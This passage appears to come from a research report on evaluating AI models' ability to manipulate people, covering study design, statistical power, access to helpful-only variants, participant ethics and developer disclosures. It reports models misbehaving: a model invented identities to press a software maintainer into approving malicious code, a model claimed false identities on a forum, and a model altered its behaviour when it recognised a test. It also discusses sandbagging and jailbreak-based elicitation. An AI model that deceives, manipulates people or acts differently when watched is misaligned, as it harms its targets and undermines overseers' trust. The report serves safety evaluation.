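The rival explanation is that the health cards were unusually persuasive. The researchers presented them as reviews from a focus group, such as a user's account of falling asleep within 15 minutes. The finance cards, which contained analysts' views, and the policy cards, which summarised search results, may have been less vivid. The health cards flipped 46% of opposing beliefs, more than the finance or policy cards did.

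Judging by the counts, each explanation seems to account for a different part of the result. Under explicit steering, the model flipped 55% of beliefs in health and 49% in policy, but the odds ratio was lower in health (1.42, compared with 2.10 in policy). If the health cards had flipped only as many beliefs as the policy cards, the health ratio would have been about 2.7. The strong control therefore seems to explain most of the weak result under explicit steering. This comparison is rough, because a preference between two unfamiliar supplements is probably easier to change than a political opinion.

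The cards were the same for both prompts, so a strong control can't explain why the model flipped 55% of health beliefs under explicit steering and 41% under non-explicit steering. Something seems to have held the model back under non-explicit steering, possibly safety training or the rule against making up information. The model knew nothing about an invented supplement beyond a short description, so the rule left it with little to say. The funds in the finance studies were also invented, but there the model could draw on general knowledge of companies and markets.

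An evaluator could test these explanations separately. If a helpful-only version did much better on health with the same prompts, that would suggest the safeguards were the cause. Removing the rule against invention from the non-explicit prompt would show how much the rule mattered. Rewriting the health cards as expert summaries would show how much of the low odds ratio came from the control.

*Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026), Google DeepMind's announcement of the research, says that the study was meant to demonstrate general manipulation capabilities and that the company tests safeguards separately. But if safeguards lowered the health scores, the study measured a mixture of capability and safeguards in that domain.

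### Could the test have detected an improvement?

Kowal and colleagues criticise a different part of the evidence, the 2025 comparison between Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google found no significant difference in efficacy, but Kowal and colleagues argue that the test had too little statistical power to reliably detect a real difference. On average, the odds of belief change roughly doubled from the older model to the newer one, and some of the error bars covered almost the whole chart.

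An illustrative calculation shows how many people such a comparison needs. Suppose the older model changes 10% of participants' minds, which is odds of 1 to 9. Doubling the odds gives 2 to 9, or 18.2%. For an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.182 × 0.818) / (0.182 − 0.10)² ≈ 280 people

Google's description leaves it unclear whether each model talked to 421 people or the 421 were split between the two models. If they were split equally, each model had about 210 participants, and the chance of detecting a doubling was about 68%.

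The chance of detecting a doubling was probably lower for flipped beliefs, because only people who start on the opposite side can flip. In the 2026 policy studies, about 44% of participants started there. If the proportion was similar in 2025, a test with 210 people per model had only about 93 who could flip, and just over a one-in-three chance of detecting a doubling. Even with 421 people per model, the chance would have been just over 60%. An evaluator would need to recruit about 630 people per model to get 280 who could flip.

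The number of people needed depends heavily on the starting rate and the size of the improvement. Detecting a doubling of the odds from a starting rate of 30% takes only about 140 people per group, while detecting a 50% increase in the odds from 10% takes about 910. Smaller improvements like the second may be common between one model and the next, and a test designed to detect a doubling would miss most of them.

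Kowal and colleagues conclude that Gemini 3 Pro was most likely more effective than its predecessor. This is a reasonable best guess, but error bars that wide are also consistent with little or no improvement. The March 2026 studies don't settle the question because they didn't retest Gemini 2.5 Pro, though they measured Gemini 3 Pro much more precisely, with a policy odds ratio of 2.10 (95% interval 1.64 to 2.69).

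The criticism weakens Google's comparison between models more than its decision about the critical level, which also relied on the distance from the alert threshold. The most useful figure for that decision is the top of the confidence interval. If it is below the threshold, the test supports the claim that the model is not dangerous enough to trigger the alert. If the interval includes the threshold, the study was too small to rule out that the model is that dangerous, whatever the average result. Readers would need to know the threshold to tell which is the case.

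### From the laboratory to the world

The critical level is about severe harm in the world, and a laboratory result can't establish that without further argument. King cautions that the behaviour in the studies doesn't necessarily predict behaviour outside them. The participants faced no real harm, and each talked alone with the model by text. People disagree about how much an effect measured this way would shrink or grow in real use.

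Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that the effects mostly don't carry over. In the 2026 US midterm elections, one campaign that used chatbots for text-message canvassing got a reply from only 1.7% of the voters it targeted. Among the participants whom Hackenburg and colleagues later recontacted, the AI's immediate effect was 12.9 points, of which 1.9 remained months later. If everyone who replied to the campaign had moved by the same amounts, the average effect across all targeted voters would be about 0.2 points immediately and about 0.03 points months later.

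Tadepalli's other evidence is less convincing. Republicans paid for about 90% of the AI-generated advertising in those elections, yet the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. But advertisements aren't conversations, and polls can be wrong for many reasons. Tadepalli also cites OpenAI's first report on covert influence operations, in which none of the five operations gained a real audience. Those operations used much older models, and a company can only report the operations it catches.

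The main obstacle to mass persuasion may be getting people's attention. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Simon (2026) cites an estimate that AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter once the cost of reaching people is included, compared with $100 for traditional methods. That saving is modest given how cheap the conversations themselves are. Hackenburg and colleagues likewise say of their own results that a message's reach can matter more for mass persuasion than its persuasiveness.

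Laboratory tests can also underestimate what a model would do. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, judges that AI's overall persuasive ability in the world is probably below a typical professional's, but argues that experiments don't bring out all of it. In an OpenAI test, contractors rated GPT-4o's written arguments at about the 78th percentile of human ones from a Reddit debating forum. When researchers from Zurich secretly used the model on the forum itself, it reached about the 98th percentile for changing users' minds. The measures were different, so the gap isn't all due to elicitation. But on the forum the model also claimed false identities, including that of a trauma counsellor, which an ethical laboratory study would not allow.

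The attention problem reduces the danger of some threats more than others. A campaign that texts strangers has to win their attention first, so laboratory results probably overstate its influence. A scammer whose target replies every day already has that attention, as does a misaligned model that works alongside an engineer, so the failure of campaign chatbots is weak evidence about either of them.

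## Access, protection of participants and disclosure

How far outsiders can check a manipulation score depends on which of the three routes they can use. Anyone can recalculate the Gemini 3 Pro percentages from the published counts, but hardly anyone outside Google could repeat the test on a version without refusal training.

### Who can use each route

| Evaluator | Version without refusal training | Additional post-training | Prompts and jailbreaks |
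|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Yes, if it saved or made one | Yes | Yes |
| Invited outside tester | If the developer supplies one | Only with the developer's help | Yes, sometimes with filters off |
| Ordinary customer | No | Only through a public fine-tuning service | Yes, with filters on |
| Anyone with an open-weight model | They can strip out the refusals or train a published base model | Yes | Yes |

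Customers can't always be sure which model they are testing. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that when Anthropic's filters flagged a request to Claude Fable 5 in Anthropic's coding tool, an older model answered instead, and evaluators had to search the logs to find this out. Through the API, the same flag produced a refusal. The filters mainly concern biology and hacking, so they would rarely interrupt an argument about housing policy, but they might flag a simulated office in which the model tries to obtain a password.

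Anthropic also offers Mythos, a version with looser safeguards, to vetted organisations. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) invites applications from people working on cybersecurity or biomedical research. This access wouldn't help much in evaluating manipulation, because Anthropic relaxes the safeguards only in those fields. In Anthropic's September tests, the fully trained model still refused to run influence campaigns.

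Biology also provides a good example of what special access can add. For its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), the biosecurity group SecureBio received several variants of one checkpoint from OpenAI, including an unreleased variant with no biological safeguards. Because the variants shared a checkpoint, differences between them should mostly reflect the safeguards. SecureBio found that an early variant with the external filters off rarely refused requests about evading biological screening. OpenAI then supplied an updated variant that refused all of them.

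SecureBio had 18 days between first access and its final report, which it delivered four days before the release. That may be enough for a set of biology questions, but a manipulation test needs ethics approval, hundreds of participants and ideally a second measurement months later. A developer that wanted outsiders to run such a test before release would probably have to give them an early checkpoint, which may be less capable of manipulation than the final model.

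Outsiders can therefore disprove a developer's claim that a model lacks a capability more easily than they can confirm it. Without special access, they have to trust the developer's measurements, though they can still examine its documents, as Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* does for transparency and verifiability.

### Securing an unlocked model

An unlocked model would be as useful to a scammer as to an evaluator. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026, version 3.1) recommends "Security Level 2+" for any model that reaches its critical level for manipulation. This is the second level of a scale from the research organisation RAND, plus measures such as background checks and round-the-clock incident response to protect against insiders and well-resourced criminal groups. Google doesn't recommend anything more costly because it expects harm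 from manipulation to develop relatively slowly and thinks society can defend itself in other ways.

It makes sense to protect an unlocked version from the start, because an evaluator can't know whether it reaches the critical level until the test is over. A model trained specifically to manipulate needs the most care. Refusals are easy to remove from stolen weights, so a thief gains little by taking a helpful-only version instead of the released one, but extra training may have added a skill that the thief couldn't have added. Deleting the trained version after the test removes this risk but prevents anyone from repeating the test.

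The evaluator also has to stop the model from reaching people outside the study. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) describes the July incident at the AI Security Institute, which had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' hacking filters. In 10 of 122 runs, an agent took unsanctioned action aimed at real people or organisations. In one of these runs, Claude Mythos 5 invented identities to press a software maintainer into approving malicious code. The code was not accepted, and the institute found no evidence of real-world harm, but it acknowledged that its own configuration had partly enabled the behaviour. *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that Anthropic considered the behaviour severe.

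Although this was a hacking test, the maintainer became the target of a manipulation attempt without agreeing to take part. A model being tested for manipulation should be able to contact only the study's participants, through an interface the evaluator controls.

### Protecting participants

Evaluators can avoid much of the possible harm by choosing outcomes that don't matter outside the study. Google did this with invented supplements and hypothetical investments. Similarly, a participant in a simulated office can give away a password that doesn't unlock anything. Evaluators should only simulate attempts to influence someone's real medication, savings or willingness to use violence.

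An altered model can also harm people in ways unrelated to the topic. The helpful-only GPT-4o, for example, sometimes recommended suicide. If participants talk to a model like this, a person or an automated filter has to check its messages before participants see them. The evaluator should then report how many messages the check blocked, because blocking them may reduce the measured effect.

Large samples make rare harms likely. Suppose that one participant in a thousand would suffer lasting distress. The chance that a study of 4,603 people, the number needed for the 0.1% threshold, harms at least one of them is

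1 − 0.999⁴⁶⁰³ ≈ 99%

and the expected number is between four and five. An evaluator can reduce that number by excluding people in a crisis or with a relevant illness, but they may also be the easiest to manipulate. If a model affects only a susceptible 2% of people, screening them out lowers the measured effect to zero. An ethical study may therefore have to underestimate the danger to the people most at risk.

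#### Consent and debriefing

Participants who know a model's goal will probably resist, so most manipulation tests conceal it. Researchers can still ask people to agree to a conversation with an AI that may try to influence them and may say false things. This warning makes participants more guarded than a real victim would be. Hiding the purpose completely is more realistic but needs a stronger justification. The American Psychological Association's ethics code allows deception only if the study's value justifies it and no design without deception would work. It rules out deception about anything researchers expect to cause severe emotional distress.

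After the test, the researchers explain what they concealed and let participants withdraw their data. They should also correct the specific false claims the model made, because a general statement that some claims were false leaves participants to guess which ones. In Costello and colleagues' experiments, a corrective conversation reversed the conspiracy beliefs that the model had induced. Measuring participants' beliefs again after the debriefing shows whether the correction worked.

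Debriefing participants immediately makes it impossible to measure how long the effect of manipulation would have lasted. Anthropic's higher manipulation tier requires long-term change in belief, so a study that corrects people immediately can't show whether a model reaches it. An evaluator could try to change a harmless belief and delay the debriefing to measure persistence, though if the belief is trivial, the effect may fade faster.

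#### Ethics review

An independent committee should approve the design before anyone takes part. It needs to read transcripts of the altered model talking to simulated participants under the study's prompts, because it could learn little about what people will encounter from a description of the released model. It can also set a rule for stopping early, such as ending the study if a certain number of participants become distressed. In the United States, the federal rules on human research apply mostly to institutions that receive federal money, so a private developer may have no legal duty to seek review.

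### What simulated listeners can replace

Evaluators can use simulated listeners to run tests that no ethics committee would approve on people. Simulated listeners are good for measuring attempt rates on extreme subjects, discarding weak steering prompts and checking whether a model can carry out the practical steps of a campaign.

Automated tests are much worse at predicting effects on people. Gausen argues that they can detect persuasive arguments in a model's replies, but that how well an argument works depends on the context and the listener's existing beliefs. She considers randomised trials the gold standard for measuring how well arguments work. Similarly, Anthropic calls its Mythos 5.1 result inconclusive because only people can show whether a target comes to trust the model and whether a changed belief lasts.

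Relationships are the hardest case because they take time to form and the study may do harm. Gausen reports long-running experiments in which people sought more AI companionship while enjoying it less. Moderately relationship-seeking models created the strongest attachment. A ten-minute test would miss this effect, but a study long enough to detect it could leave participants attached to a model they then lose. A reasonable compromise is to use simulations to choose the prompts, then run the smallest human study that can answer the question, on a harmless version of the task.

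### What developers disclose

Google, xAI and Anthropic still treat manipulation as a severe risk to assess, but OpenAI no longer tracks persuasion in its own framework.

In version 3.1 of its framework, from April 2026, Google keeps harmful manipulation as a critical capability level and still calls it exploratory. The level covers only misuse. A separate level for misaligned models concerns awareness of their situation and evasion of oversight, and its definition doesn't mention persuading staff. Google says it seeks to apply "appropriate scaffolding, inference compute, and other augmentations" when it tests models. Scaffolding means the tools and software around a model, and inference compute is the computing it uses while answering. This wording could include any of the three routes, but it doesn't commit Google to using them.

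xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) relies on one game, MakeMeSay, which OpenAI designed. The tested model has 15 turns to get another model to say a secret word without using the word itself, and it loses if its opponent guesses the word. Against Grok 3 Mini, Grok 4.20 won 8% of games, compared with 13% for Grok 4. xAI reasons that a model that does badly at such a simple manipulation task poses no significant risk from advanced persuasion.

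That conclusion depends on Grok 4.20 having tried, and xAI gives no attempt rate. The fall is also odd, because Grok 4.20 beat Grok 4 on seven of the eight other dangerous-capability tests listed alongside this one. The fall could be chance, but xAI doesn't give the number of games, which is needed to judge that. A gap of 5 percentage points would be about 1.2 standard errors with 100 games per model and about 3.7 with 1,000.

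xAI describes the results as "pre-mitigation", meaning from before it added safeguards. It counts refusal training as a safeguard, but it also says that results come from the final deployed checkpoint unless otherwise stated. Grok 4.20 may therefore have played without refusal training, or with that training but without the filters around the model.

Anthropic's manipulation tiers come from its Frontier Compliance Framework, which it uses to meet the EU Code and California's law on frontier AI. A model reaches the lower tier if it can automate more than half of the infrastructure steps in an influence campaign that would normally need several sophisticated actors. Anthropic says it tested a helpful-only variant of Mythos 5.1 and gives the number of runs. Its account of the influence-campaign test doesn't say how often the variant refused or whether the helpful-only training had damaged its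 other abilities. Anthropic also says it ran all the tests in that part of the card on the final snapshot, but doesn't explain how the variant relates to that snapshot.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, reviews the newer system card for Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, in which the test continues. In 43% of the transcripts from a general audit of Mythos 5.2's behaviour, Anthropic found signs that the model had treated the situation as a test and let this affect a substantive choice. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that Anthropic barely estimates how the model's behaviour changed. Readers of a manipulation score would need such an estimate too.

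OpenAI tracked persuasion in its first Preparedness Framework, in 2023, but removed it in April 2025 and said it would handle the risk in other ways, such as usage rules. Its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers three tracked categories: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement.

| Developer | Does it still track manipulation? | Model and elicitation | Target | Missing information |
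|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Yes, as exploratory | Gemini 3 Pro, steering prompts | People | Attempt rate and alert threshold |
| xAI | Yes | Grok 4.20, "pre-mitigation" | Grok 3 Mini | Attempt rate, number of games and how xAI made the version |
| Anthropic | Yes, through its compliance framework | Mythos 5.1, helpful-only variant | Simulated users | Attempt rate and controls for damage |
| OpenAI | No | GPT-6.2, no tracked category for persuasion | None | Any result for a tracked persuasion category |

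Google used human participants but described only prompting as a way to elicit manipulation. Anthropic removed much of the model's restraint but tested it only on simulated users. Combining human participants with a less restrained model would give much better evidence than either approach alone. It would also expose people to that model, which may be one reason such studies are rare.

### What the EU Code requires

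The EU's AI Act imposes safety duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out one way to meet them. Developers may demonstrate compliance by other means, and the European Commission's powers to enforce the Act's rules were due to begin on 2 August 2026 (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025).

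ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) notes that the Code names harmful manipulation as one of four risks that need particular attention, alongside loss of control, cyber offence, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Signatories have to develop scenarios for how each risk they identify could cause harm. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template that draws mainly on the Code, describes harmful manipulation as "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs" through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting. The targets are large populations or high-stakes decision-makers. An automated scam that reaches millions would seem to qualify, and an attempt to influence the engineers who control a powerful model might, but a single romance scam probably wouldn't.

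According to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), Appendix 3.2 requires signatories to use elicitation methods that are at least state of the art and minimise both under-elicitation and deception by the model. The methods, for example fine-tuning and prompt engineering, must match what likely misusers could do and how the developer expects people to use the model. A test that uses only prompts would therefore be hard to defend if the scenario involved a state able to train the model.

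Under METR's template, the developer also gives independent evaluators the most capable versions of its model, including ones with minimal safety measures, unless the model qualifies as similarly safe or safer compared with an earlier one. METR cautions that the template may not comply fully with the Code, so it is better evidence of good practice than of legal duty.

OpenAI signed the Code in 2025, so it presumably has to assess harmful manipulation for the EU even though its own framework no longer tracks persuasion. That assessment needn't appear in a public system card. In METR's template, the EU's AI Office receives a full report on each model, while the public gets summaries where necessary. If a system card gives no attempt rate, the developer may have measured it without publishing it. Signatories are still working out what to test for. CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses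 AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation* describes a meeting of the signatories' taskforce on how to identify manipulation scenarios.

### What a report must state

Evaluators have good reason to withhold working jailbreaks, training examples and the most effective steering prompts. They can share these confidentially with a regulator or another evaluator. Readers can judge the effort without them if the report includes the following facts:

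- The version tested, with its checkpoint, date, reasoning setting and active filters. "Pre-mitigation" is too vague unless the evaluator lists which safeguards were absent.
- The route, and how much work went into it. For a prompt, this means the level of pressure and the number of alternatives tried. For training, it means the kind and number of examples and whether they included the tested task.
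- The attempt rate for each task and technique, with the definition of an attempt and the grader's agreement with people. The effect per attempt should appear beside the effect per conversation.
- The ability controls, meaning how the altered and released models compared on harmless persuasion and general tasks, and what checks the evaluator made for sandbagging.
- The sample size, as the number of people or independent trials in each group, with the control condition, confidence intervals and any threshold fixed in advance. If the listeners were simulated, the report should name the model that played them.
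- The differences from the released model, including later training, lost warmth or skill, tools and safeguards, with a judgement about whether each makes the score too high or too low for the threat in question.
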